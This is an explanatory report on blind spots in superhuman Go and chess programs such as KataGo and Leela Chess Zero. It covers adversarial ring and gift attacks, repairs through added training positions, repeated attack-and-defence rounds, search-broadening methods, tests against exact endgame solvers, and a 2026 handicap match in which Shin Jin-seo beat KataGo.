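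The tests covered KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a program called CGI. Without search, adding up to two stones led each program's policy network to a losing move in 92–97% of games. Adding only one stone did so in 70% of games for KataGo and 87–93% for the others. KataGo's value network had no such advantage, as one added stone made its estimate of who was winning badly wrong in 99% of games, compared with 90% for Leela Zero, a much weaker program.

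In the paper's detailed results, two stones led KataGo with 50 visits to a losing move in 68% of games (13 of 19). The abstract mistakenly gives this figure as 58%, which is the share of games where KataGo's estimate of who was winning became badly wrong.

Human reviewers recognised every losing move by a network playing without search as a mistake, but only 70% of those made with search, even though they saw the better move for comparison. Some of the remaining 30% may therefore reflect hard positions rather than blind spots.

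The researchers behind the ring attack also objected that in the altered history KataGo has just played a pointless move, which it would rarely do in a real game, and that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues accept that they could not steer a program into the positions they found. Their method shows that programs make errors in positions close to ordinary ones, but not that an opponent can bring those positions about.

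Similar errors appeared in NoGo, a game played on a Go board in which captures are illegal. In 10 of 20 games, adding stones made a trained network play a move that a much weaker program could recognise as a mistake. The weaker program had lost all 1,000 games against that network.

### Adding ring positions to KataGo's training

For the repair, Wu started a small share of KataGo's self-play games in the middle of a ring attack. He chose positions from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting versions, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties or eyes. At first 0.08% of games started this way, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players sent in other kinds of ring.

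The repair worked well against the original adversary. By May 2023, that adversary won 119 of 2,050 games against KataGo's newest large network without search, and none of 50 when KataGo searched with 32 visits.

The researchers then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, using another 1,155 GPU-days. The adversary still attacked rings, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. It won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. Its win rate against the unrepaired KataGo at 4,096 visits fell from 97% to 56%, so the new attack was partly specific to the repaired network.

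Tseng and colleagues then attacked KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024. One of their adversaries exploited a weakness unrelated to rings, using what they named the gift attack. KataGo needlessly places a stone, which lets the adversary capture two stones at once. Normally KataGo could then capture one stone in return, but the adversary arranges the board so that this would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. A human would not offer the two stones. KataGo's network had trained with this rule and receives a list of the moves the rule forbids, so missing information about the rule can't explain the mistake.

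In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and from a new ring attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 network with a larger, longer ring.

The table shows results from the full version by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024). The last column gives the attacker's training compute as a share of KataGo's, including the compute used to train any earlier adversary it started from. The original attack is listed at 10% rather than 14% because this version uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

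| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2022, unrepaired | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
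| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

Adversaries' win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 75% over a year of further repair. This doesn't mean KataGo got worse, because a different adversary attacked each network, and the researchers had stopped training the first adversary early to meet a conference deadline.

More search helped against some attacks more than others. It cut the win rate of the December 2023 ring attack by more than half, but the May 2024 attack still won most of its games. The gift attack also weakened at high visit counts, although it worked well at 512 visits, where KataGo is already superhuman.

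### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each repair stops only known attacks, one response is to keep finding new attacks and training against them. Tseng and colleagues did this for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 KataGo and the original ring adversary. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then froze the defender and trained the adversary to beat it.

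At 256 visits, the defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training against. It also continued to beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, because its training data still included games against them. But it rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though its opponents were playing very bad Go, and it remained easy to beat when it used only a few visits.

The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All the adversaries in the series used rings, but they varied the ring's size and position and the stones inside it. A human would find these versions about equally easy to defend against, but the network evidently did not learn to stop the next one by learning to stop the last.

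Training that adversary through all nine rounds took 7,337 GPU-days, or 26% of the compute used to train the defender. About three quarters of the defender's compute went into training the 2022 KataGo that it started from.

Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker that had never played against the intermediate defenders. It started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings, but it still found a ring attack. They call this attack the atari attack, after the Go term for a stone or group that the opponent can capture on the next move. The attacker leaves many of its own stones in atari around a long ring. KataGo could save itself by capturing some of them, but it fills the ring's last liberty instead.

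More search restored the defence against two of the attackers. The atari attack, which used only 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won just 4%, and further training did not help. A new ring attack won 91% at 512 visits and also failed at high visit counts.

The defender also lost some general strength through its training. With 4,096 visits each, the unrepaired 2022 KataGo beat it in 66% of their games.

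### Replacing convolution with a transformer

If Go programs misjudge rings of stones because a convolutional network passes information from neighbour to neighbour, a transformer might avoid the problem. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer and trained it from scratch, using only self-play games, so it could not inherit errors from KataGo's data.

Its training took 563 GPU-days, far less than KataGo's, and it was weaker than KataGo when both used the same amount of search. The team estimated that, with 32,768 visits, it played at the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals.

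Without further training, the original ring adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11×11 boards, where information has much less distance to travel.

In this case, training the attacking adversary took 4.67 times as much compute in total as training the defending transformer. Most of that went into the original adversary, but the retraining alone used about 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters of the transformer's total.

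The experiment makes it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that only meets opponents that play as it does is unlikely to explore such positions. But the transformer's training had no added ring positions, so the experiment doesn't show how a transformer would do with them. A much larger transformer might also do better. Tseng and colleagues cite one result in favour of changing the design. ResTNet, a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, was stronger than a convolutional network of similar size and handled a set of ring positions better, though it still got some wrong.

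### How much do these attacks prove?

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position and play hundreds of thousands of games against a copy that never changed. This was realistic for KataGo, which anyone can download, but few people would have the same access to a private program that keeps learning. Access also mattered more for finding the weakness than for using it. Pelrine needed only game records, and people have beaten FineArt, whose code and network are private. An expert could also carry out ring attacks by hand against KataGo's repaired networks and the transformer.

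Go programs can quickly be trained to beat a fixed attack. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. In their experiments so far, however, every defended program lost to a newly trained attacker, although some of those attackers stopped winning when the program searched more.

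KataGo learned the ring positions that Wu added but kept failing on rings of other shapes, which could mean either that it lacked data or that it failed to learn. Only a few tenths of a percent of its training games used the added positions, but the nine-round defender trained on a far larger share and still lost to new rings. Adding more positions of the same few kinds is therefore unlikely to be enough.

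### The 2026 transformer networks

KataGo's self-play began moving to transformers in August 2026. Researchers could use these models to test the combination that Tseng and colleagues left out, because KataGo's training run has included ring positions for years. The models also have far more training data than the transformer trained for 563 GPU-days did.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against ring attacks, or a newly trained attack on any KataGo network later than May 2024, so it is unknown whether the current program still has the weakness. Playing the 2022 adversary against the new networks would reveal little, because KataGo's repaired convolutional networks already beat it. A useful test would be to train a new adversary against the new networks and report its win rate at several levels of search, including 65,536 visits, where the May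 2024 network still lost more than half its games.

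## Does practice from unusual positions widen what a program handles well?

Wu had added unusual positions to KataGo's training before he added the ring positions. In 2019, he had the program practise a single Go problem for a week to see whether self-play could teach it about shapes that ordinary games never produce. It learned the problem well, but it is less clear how far such practice helps beyond the positions added to training.

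### A week on one Go problem

The problem is number 120 in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection that the Go master Inoue Dosetsu Inseki compiled in 1713. It covers the whole board, and the aim is to find the best score each side can achieve, not just which side wins. Huge groups race to capture each other with no move to spare, and an early choice can matter a hundred moves later. According to Jane Street, earlier programs missed many of the key moves because the shapes were so unusual and the fights required such precise play.

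Wu took KataGo's strongest network and trained it for a week on 28 graphics processors. About 70% of its self-play games started from positions in the problem. The other 30% were ordinary games, which helped the network keep its general skill. About a sixth of the problem games began at the problem's starting position. The rest began partway through lines that people had analysed or that KataGo preferred early in the week. Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019), a website about the problem, reports over 18,000 positions in its collection of variations, which the training drew on.

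KataGo received only the positions, not the analysts' answers, and learned by playing them out. Wu also kept adjusting the komi, the points White receives for moving second, to the value KataGo currently estimated as fair. A one-point mistake could then lose the game.

Wu described the week's progress in a forum thread started by Cassandra (2019), *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*. The network soon stopped making its crudest mistakes. In the middle of the week, however, it favoured a line in which Black wins a large fight, because it had not yet found White's refutation. For a time, it rated that fight as so bad for White that, when playing White, it avoided the whole formation within the first ten moves, often losing by 5 to 10 points instead.

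In ordinary self-play, White's avoidance of these positions would have ended the practice the network needed to correct the error. But many of these games started past the point where White was turning away, so the network kept playing such positions and eventually found the refutation. The starting positions probably helped it escape the error, but Wu did not test this. He listed training only on games that start from the first move as an experiment still to do.

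The move that took longest to learn is a guzumi, a Go move that deliberately makes an ugly shape. Thomas Redecker, an amateur who runs the website, had found it after searching for three months. Wu noticed KataGo strongly suggesting it only in the last two days.

Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *My Guzumi* (2022) calculates that the move gains Black just one point overall, removing four points of White's territory on the right but losing Black three points on the left. The move rules out the fight that KataGo had wrongly favoured, so the network was unlikely to choose it before finding the fight's refutation. Redecker also suggests that one point was too little to change the winner. That explanation is less convincing, because Wu adjusted the komi so that single points would count.

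By the end of the week, KataGo had confirmed most of the surprising tactics people had found and proposed three new moves in the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points. KataGo estimated that with the new moves White would win by 2, or at least by 1. It still misjudged some lines badly, and in others it needed tens of thousands of visits to choose what seemed to be the right move.

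The experiment was informal, with one run and no control. Earlier networks had failed at the problem after far more training on ordinary games, so another week of it is unlikely to explain the improvement. But without a control, it is unclear how much the human variations, the adjusted komi and other changes each contributed.

### What later analysis made of the solution

KataGo's three new moves have held up. They all appear in the detailed solution in Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Main Line* (2022), which Redecker and his collaborators checked with help from later networks. Redecker's group also found that the 2019 network was wrong about how long Black could delay the guzumi.

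Opponents could also trick that network into a triple ko, where three captures can repeat forever and the game has no result under Japanese rules. KataGo did not support Japanese rules in 2019, so it had never trained on games that could end this way, and the failure may not have been a blind spot in the usual sense.

In 2021, Redecker found that one corner sequence could also begin with a different move. A contributor called Friday9i had already trained the network further on the problem, but it had apparently practised this version very little, because the usual order was better for White. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Variations of Our Solution (IIIb)* (2021) reports that about half of a series of self-play games from this version contained mistakes, and that more search did not reliably reduce them. The network played far better after Friday9i added those games to its training, but it still made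 some errors.

A network that had trained intensively on one problem could still fail in a neglected branch of that problem. Redecker had to find the branch and identify the mistakes by hand.

In February 2022, after 11 months of training, *Igo Hatsuyôron 120* announced that the problem had "potentially" been solved. White wins by one or two points, depending on an assumption about how the starting position arose. The network found its main line within four months, and that line did not change over the next seven months of training, although the researchers tried several ways to make the network explore alternatives.

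In *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026), a study of the Go problem Igo Hatsuyôron 120, Redecker reports that his network and one that Karl Defontaines trained by very different methods both reached the same result as the 2022 solution. This agreement makes a simple training accident less likely, but both are KataGo networks and could share an error. Matches between them also turned up several other lines that seem to lead to the same score, which the earlier work had not recognised as solutions.

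### Seeded positions and hints

Training on one problem at a time takes too much compute to cover many gaps. In 2020, KataGo's developers tried mixing outside positions into general training. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks that got 5–10% of their data from human games and other external sources, as either seeded positions or hints.

A seeded position is a place to start a self-play game. A hint also includes a move that might be unexpectedly good. The search must give that move extra noise and examine it more deeply, even if its prior is so low that the search would normally skip it.

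Even with the hint, the search may reject the move if the value network misjudges the positions that follow. The hint does not address that fault, but starting other games after the move could help, because the value network would then learn from their real results.

One target was the flying dagger, a complicated corner opening named after the professional player Mi Yuting. It has so many branches that a small error can ruin the whole sequence. The developers hoped the new networks would handle it much better, but expected some mistakes to remain.

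The developers also warned that the new networks might be slightly weaker than the old ones when the two played each other. They suggested that a network has to use some of its capacity on shapes that rarely occur in its own games. A small loss would not show that the training had failed, because two networks that both avoid an opening will seldom reach it when they play each other, and handling it better would hardly affect their results. But the hoped-for gain against other opponents was untested when the networks came out.

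Later work on Igo Hatsuyoron 120 gives some informal support for hints. Defontaines used them, and Redecker credits them with helping KataGo detect its own wrong evaluations, though he could not get them to work himself. Redecker instead played his network against Defontaines's to expose mistakes his own network had missed, which required a second network with different knowledge.

### Choosing starting positions automatically

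People have to choose the seeds and hints, so these methods are limited to gaps that somebody suspects. Trudeau and Bowling's *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) introduces Go-Exploit, a method in which the program collects its own archive of starting positions. Each self-play game begins either at the normal start or from a position drawn at random from the archive, and then continues as in AlphaZero.

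Two of the four versions tested stored positions that the program had reached in its games. The other two stored positions that it had only considered during search, which adds some lines that neither side chose to play.

Starting games from later positions should improve the value network in two ways. The games are shorter, so the same number of recorded positions comes from more finished games, and the network trains on more independent results. AlphaZero makes random move choices only in its opening moves, but with later starts these choices occur at many stages of the game, which gives the network a wider range of late positions.

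The table compares standard AlphaZero with the range of results across the four versions of Go-Exploit. Value error is the mean squared difference between the network's estimate and the game's final result, measured on positions from self-play games that began from the normal starting position.

| Measure | Connect Four | 9×9 Go |
|---|---:|---:|
| Games finished per training step, AlphaZero | 147 | 75 |
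| Games finished per training step, Go-Exploit | over 323 | over 147 |
| Value error, AlphaZero | 0.196 | 0.293 |
| Value error, Go-Exploit | 0.151–0.170 | 0.214–0.241 |
| Go-Exploit's win rate against AlphaZero after 300 steps | 48–58% | 75–80% |
| Go-Exploit's win rate against AlphaZero at the end | 59–64% | 64–67% |

Go-Exploit's value networks were more accurate than AlphaZero's even in games from the normal start, the only kind AlphaZero had trained on. But each network predicted the results of its own games, so part of the difference could come from Go-Exploit playing more predictably. The experiment also does not separate the effect of more varied positions from the effect of finishing more games.

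Go-Exploit's main benefit was faster learning. In 9×9 Go, it and AlphaZero ended with similar win rates against a fixed search program. In Connect Four, AlphaZero could also reach Go-Exploit's final level with different settings, but more slowly. Each comparison used 30 training runs per method, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to one unusual run.

KataGo already varied its starting positions somewhat by sampling opening moves from its policy network and occasionally branching off from a game. When Trudeau and Bowling added these techniques to AlphaZero in Connect Four, the techniques helped only a little, much less than Go-Exploit did. Other parts of KataGo's method, such as forced visits, improved Go-Exploit further.

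These results show better general play, but Trudeau and Bowling did not look for blind spots. Their archive contained only positions that the program had played or searched. If the program never searches the moves that build a ring, no ring will enter the archive. Go-Exploit can give the program more practice in positions at the edge of what it explores, but has no direct way of reaching positions far beyond that edge.

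### Extra weight for surprising positions

Training can also give more weight to some of the positions already collected. During the week of training on Igo Hatsuyoron 120, KataGo trained more often on positions where the search results had differed greatly from the policy network's predictions.

The measure of surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the search's distribution of visits, $\pi$, and the priors, $p$:

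$$\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}$$

Suppose the policy network gives one move a prior of 0.99 and another 0.01, but the search gives the second move 90% of the visits. The surprise is about 3.8. If the priors were 0.9 and 0.1 and the search gave the first move 95% of the visits, the surprise would be only about 0.02. The policy network can learn much more from the first position, so repeating that position makes better use of training time.

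Wu had found this to be a mild improvement in separate tests. It should help most with moves that the search rarely finds, since a single discovery can then affect the network more. It cannot help with a move that receives no visits. If the search and the policy network both miss a winning move, their outputs match and the position counts as unsurprising.

### A network for small boards

The trade-off between specialised and general skill is clearest in a network that KataGo's developers trained for 9×9 boards in 2023. They had spent a few months computing an opening book, a stored tree of analysed openings, but the main network misjudged too many important variations. So they trained a version of that network almost entirely on 9×9 games for about three months, using three powerful home graphics processors.

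KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* lists the sources of the starting positions: the abandoned opening book, known blind spots, games by people and other programs, and matches in which one side had far more computing power. In fast games with varied openings, the new network was sometimes up to 200 Elo points stronger than the main one. The gain depended heavily on the openings and the amount of search.

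The network became worse at 19×19. Its estimates of who was ahead drifted, and it seemed to have forgotten some important corner sequences. The developers had included a few games on boards from 7×7 to 11×11 to preserve its sense of scale, but none at 19×19. They also expected it to misplay a small share of 9×9 variations that the main network handled better, because it had acquired different blind spots. Additional practice can therefore introduce some blind spots while removing others.

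Networks can handle boards somewhat larger than those they trained on, but not much larger ones. KataGo describes a small network that trained on boards no larger than 15×15 and could probably still play 19×19 well by the standards of human amateurs. The official networks begin to play nonsensically on boards more than 30 points wide. Friday9i spent several months training a version for large boards, and it almost always beats the official networks on them.

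### Making the search look elsewhere

The improved 9×9 network made the opening books practical. KataGo's method for building them also deals with overlooked moves without anyone having to identify them first. After the search picks a move in a position, the program adds that move to the book, bans it, and searches again. Visits that would have gone to the banned move go to the alternatives, including some that a normal search would barely examine.

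In the 9×9 books, each expansion used up to 500,000 visits, and every position had at least 10,000. The developers found this extremely effective at revealing blind spots in the openings the books covered.

The method also showed how mistakes grow with board size. On 7×7, the main lines stayed almost unchanged while the book grew fiftyfold. On 8×8, the program reversed its evaluation of an important opening several times, sometimes after millions of visits. The 9×9 books remain much less certain. An update in February 2026 made them about 70% larger and corrected various blind spots and missed lines, changing some openings from a draw to a win or loss and others from a win or loss to a draw.

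A correction in a book applies only when a game reaches the corrected position or an equivalent one that the book recognises. It does not change the network. But the corrected positions can become starting points for more training, as the positions from the abandoned 9×9 book did.

### A team of different chess players

Another approach is to train several players with different habits, so that one may find moves that another misses. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy et al., 2023) extended AlphaZero to represent a team of chess players in one network. An extra input selects the player, and the training encourages the players to behave differently. AlphaStar's league also contained varied players, but mainly as training opponents, whereas this team draws on its different players when choosing a move.

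The diverse team solved about twice as many hard chess puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero. The puzzles included Penrose positions, which have blocked pawns and unusual sets of pieces and tend to mislead chess engines. A team gets more attempts at a puzzle than a single player does, so a fairer comparison is with a team of similar players, which the diverse team also beat.

Researchers can check afterwards whether any player solved a puzzle, but in a game the program has to decide which player to use. Zahavy and colleagues found that different players specialised in different openings, and that choosing one for each opening gained about 50 Elo points over AlphaZero, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57%. The gain is useful but much less dramatic than the puzzle results.

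After training on games that started from the puzzles, a single AlphaZero player solved far more of them. This suggests that lack of practice had caused many of its failures, although success on positions used in training does not show that it would solve new ones.

### Cost, knowledge and reach

The table compares what the methods require with the evidence that they help beyond the positions chosen for them.

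| Method | Cost | Who must know about the gap? | Evidence of wider gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one Go problem | A week on 28 processors at first, then many months | People, to supply the problem and its variations | Errors remained in neglected branches of the same problem |
| Seeds and hints | 5–10% of the training data | People; a hint also needs a candidate move | Hoped for, but not measured |
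| Go-Exploit | Little beyond normal training if it stores played positions | Nobody | Stronger play in two small games |
| 9×9 network | Three processors for about three months | Partly people, partly game collections | Stronger in varied 9×9 openings, worse on 19×19 |
| Opening books | Long searches for every position | Nobody, though people can direct the search | None outside the book unless training uses it |
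| Surprise weighting | Very little | Nobody, but the search must find the move | A mild general improvement |
| Diverse team | Several players to train and consult | Nobody | More puzzles solved and a modest gain in games |

The first week of training on Igo Hatsuyoron 120 used more than a third as much processor time as KataGo's entire 19-day run from random play. That was reasonable for a famous problem, but repairing hundreds of separate blind spots this way would take a very large amount of processor time. Seeds and hints need much less per blind spot because they share one training run, though each added kind of position gets less practice.

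Automatic methods don't need an expert, but they differ in how far they explore. Go-Exploit and surprise weighting depend on what the program already plays or searches. Banning favourite moves pushes the search further, and a second player with different habits may find a move that the first would never search. Even with these last two methods, the program may still misjudge a good move because its value network can be wrong.

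The evidence for wider gains is also uneven. Go-Exploit has the best controls, but it was tested only in small games and not on known blind spots. The Igo Hatsuyoron work examined one problem in depth and found that good play in the main line did not ensure good play in nearby positions. Similarly, KataGo's training on ring positions stopped the original attack but not later variants. A direct test of seeds and hints would add some variations of the flying dagger to a network's training, withhold others, and compare its mistakes on both with those of a network given the same amount of ordinary training.

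## How much do blind spots reduce overall strength?

Fixing a blind spot may barely improve a program's results in ordinary matches, because the program loses few games to it until an opponent learns how to create the situations that expose it.

### What a blind spot costs in rating points

Suppose two players are equal except that one of them always loses a type of position that comes up in 1 game in 1,000. That player's expected score is 0.999 × 0.5, or 0.4995, and the opponent's is 0.5005. By the Elo formula, the opponent's lead is

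$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.5005}{0.4995}\approx 0.35$$

points. If every game has a winner, the two would have to play about four million games before the difference in their scores was twice its standard error.

Now suppose the opponent knows about the weakness and can force the position in 90% of games. The opponent wins all of those and half of the rest, for a score of 0.95 and a lead of about 510 points. The table shows the steps in between.

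| Share of games in which the position arises | Opponent's score | Opponent's lead in Elo points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.5005 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.505 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 35 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 190 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 510 |

An opponent can beat the system through a blind spot even if it is weaker in other respects. If it forced the blind-spot position in 90% of games, won those, and lost all the others, it would still score 0.9, equivalent to a lead of about 380 Elo points. This is roughly how an adversary can beat KataGo and lose to amateurs.

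A rating averages over opponents, so the effect of a blind spot depends partly on how many of them know how to exploit it. If one opponent in 1,000 can force the blind-spot position in 90% of games and the others never reach it, the program loses only about 0.3 rating points.

The Elo system uses one number per player to predict every result, which doesn't work here. A member of the team behind the ring attack gave an example in the comments on the 2023 essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Their adversary had won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo. Winning 3.5% against the top-ranked human, then rated 3828, would imply a rating of about 3245, within the world's top 250 players. Yet the adversary lost to the commenter, who called himself a weak amateur.

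### Why training has little reason to repair it

In the same comments, Wu estimated that large rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, not counting rings that are safe for other reasons. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. If large rings arise in 0.1% of games, learning to judge them correctly would gain a network at most about a third of an Elo point.

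The gain in self-play could be even smaller, because the opponent is the same network and may fail to capture the ring when it can.

Learning to judge rings may also weaken the network's play elsewhere. Wu suspected that counting a ring's liberties correctly takes a more complicated calculation than the one that works for other groups, and so would use more of the network's capacity. If this made the network even one point weaker in ordinary positions, it would be weaker overall. Training reduces average error rather than maximising Elo directly, but the trade-off is much the same.

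Nor would the repair help a network pass AlphaGo Zero's 55% test, since its expected score against its predecessor would be only 50.05%.

Wu found some support for his estimate after he added ring positions to a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's games. Within two months, the network's predictions in many such positions had changed dramatically and were still improving. He inferred that rings had previously appeared in a much smaller share of games. He was more than 70% confident that scarce data and the convolutional design together explained the weakness, though he wrote this before the test with a transformer.

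### Chess endings with known answers

In some endings, a computer can check each move against perfect play and find errors that no opponent punishes. Researchers have worked out the results of every move in chess positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and stored them in endgame tablebases.

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela Chess Zero on every distinct legal three- and four-piece endgame position in which a wrong move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win counted as correct.

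The strong network made five mistakes in about 54,000 three-piece positions without search, and none with 400 search passes. The table shows its mistakes in the four-piece endings, where each side has a king and one other piece.

| Ending | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
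| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |

Altogether, the network erred in about 1 position in 430 (0.23%) without search and 1 in 29,000 with it. A much weaker network from early in training erred in 10% of the four-piece positions without search and 0.8% with 400 passes. The strong network was more accurate without search than the weak one was with it.

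In positions with a queen against a rook, the network without search got 2% of the draws wrong, compared with about 0.15% of the wins, though only 3.4% of the positions were draws. When it searched with 400 passes, its remaining mistakes in this ending all came in positions where the forced checkmate was many moves away.

Without search, the network also did worse at distances from checkmate where fewer positions exist. A shortage of training examples could explain this, but Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase and left counting those in Leela's training games to future work. Positions at the rarer distances may also be harder.

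In some positions, search replaced a correct move with a wrong one. In one, the policy network gave a winning pawn move a prior of 35.6% and a drawing king move 34.8%. The value network rated the king move higher, and the search still chose it with 1,600 passes. It settled on the pawn move only at about 2,700 passes. In another position, where the policy network was also wrong, the search took about 12,000 passes to find a winning move.

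Haque and colleagues report that deeper search helped consistently. However, their error rates for a pawn against a rook rise between 800 and 1,600 passes. This may be a misprint, because another figure for the same ending contradicts their count of mistakes.

### KataGo against an exact solver

Go has no tablebases for the full board, but late in a game the undecided areas are often small and separate. A solver can then calculate the exact value of each area and find the best order of play. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to grade KataGo on problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In the 22 original problems, White moves first and should win by half a point, so any mistake loses the game.

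The tests also included a version of each problem with the areas clearly separated, positions from perfect games the solver played from some of these problems, and positions made by removing parts of one problem. The table shows how often a strong KataGo network chose a move that kept the best result.

| Positions | Number | Without search | With 100 visits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
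| Areas clearly separated | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| From perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier, partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves. To win, KataGo must also keep choosing winning moves as the game continues. It played on against the solver from the perfect-game positions, with 500 visits per move, and kept the win in 90.8% of them.

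KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors, narrow strips of territory that the opponent can push into one step at a time. When several corridors had similar values, the network ranked them wrongly, and it often chose a simple capture worth slightly less. The pattern recurs, so it looks more like a blind spot than unrelated mistakes. However, Husna and Müller did not test people on the same problems, so strong players may find them hard too.

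KataGo was better at finding a winning move than at finding the most valuable one. In the perfect-game positions that had a single best kind of move, the network without search kept the win 92.6% of the time but chose the most valuable move only 82.4% of the time. When several moves win, the difference between them has little effect on the results KataGo learns from. Missing the most valuable move can still matter when only that move is good enough.

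More search did not reliably help. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell as Husna and Müller increased the search towards 102,400 visits. In one problem, KataGo began choosing a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then abandoned it for a losing one. In another, almost all the visits after the first 25,600 went to a losing move. KataGo never solved some of the problems with any amount of search that Husna and Müller tried. With Leela, enough extra search corrected the mistakes in the examples that Haque and colleagues followed.

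Strong programs had surprised researchers in this way before. Awari is a board game in which players move seeds between pits and capture them. Husna and Müller recount that two of the best Awari programs were thought to play almost perfectly until 2002, when Romein and Bal checked them against a complete solution of the game and found that they chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. The programs had beaten everyone else, but this meant only that their opponents were no closer to perfect play.

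These error rates can't be compared across the games or converted into Elo points. Haque and colleagues tested every position of certain kinds, including many that wouldn't come up in sensible play. The Go problems were composed to be difficult, and half a point rarely decides a game between unequal players.

### A match with a head start

In July 2026, KataGo lost a match in Seoul to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player. The match marked ten years since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The Korea Times reports that Shin won two games to one, with a two-stone handicap.

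Lantz explains in *go lives* that in a two-stone handicap game, Black, the weaker player, puts two stones on the board before White's first move. White also received only half a point for moving second, instead of about 7.5. Before Shin had made a decision, KataGo estimated that he led by about 18.5 points and had a 99% chance of winning.

Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*, ran on four consumer graphics cards. The organisers also stopped it from calculating during Shin's turns. Even so, KataGo had a dominant record against professionals who received two handicap stones, and had often won when they received three or four.

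Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead, but KataGo upset this plan with its second move in the first game, on 17 July. The move approached Shin's stone in the upper right from three spaces away, whereas people normally play closer or extend along the side. Son Min-ho of the Korea JoongAng Daily quotes Shin as saying that the move may have lost KataGo about a point, but "made all of my preparation over the past month useless".

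Shin kept his lead into the middle of the game. Soon after move 100, he tried to split two of White's groups and failed, and he fell behind in the estimates for the first time. KataGo then captured five of his stones in a corner. He resigned after 245 moves, nearly 29 points behind.

In the second game, two days later, KataGo invaded the lower right corner, and Shin answered with a complicated sequence he had memorized, so he didn't have to work out the moves himself. Both sides followed it for 53 moves, by which point a quarter of the board was settled. That left KataGo fewer places to win back 18 points.

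Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) identifies the sequence as the flying dagger, the opening that KataGo's developers once singled out for extra training. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* calls it the "AlphaGo joseki" (a joseki is a standard corner sequence). Neither report suggests that KataGo misplayed it. Shin seems to have chosen it because it was long and familiar to him.

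He avoided fighting for only part of the game. According to the Korea JoongAng Daily, he checked the clock midway through, saw that he had time to spare, and cut White's large central group in two. His estimated chance of winning dipped to 89%, but he won by 4.5 points.

The third game was calmer. KataGo tried a different opening, and Shin built up territory. Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* describes him knowingly accepting small losses in the upper right to keep the position simple. Shin won by 11.5 points.

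### What the match can and cannot show

KataGo gained points in all three games, turning a deficit of about 18.5 into a lead of 29 in the first and cutting it to 4.5 in the second and 11.5 in the third. These margins are only a rough guide to strength, because a player who is ahead will often give up points for safety. But they fit the usual view that KataGo is much stronger than Shin, and that two handicap stones made up most of the difference in these games. Some analysts had suggested beforehand that a person might need six.

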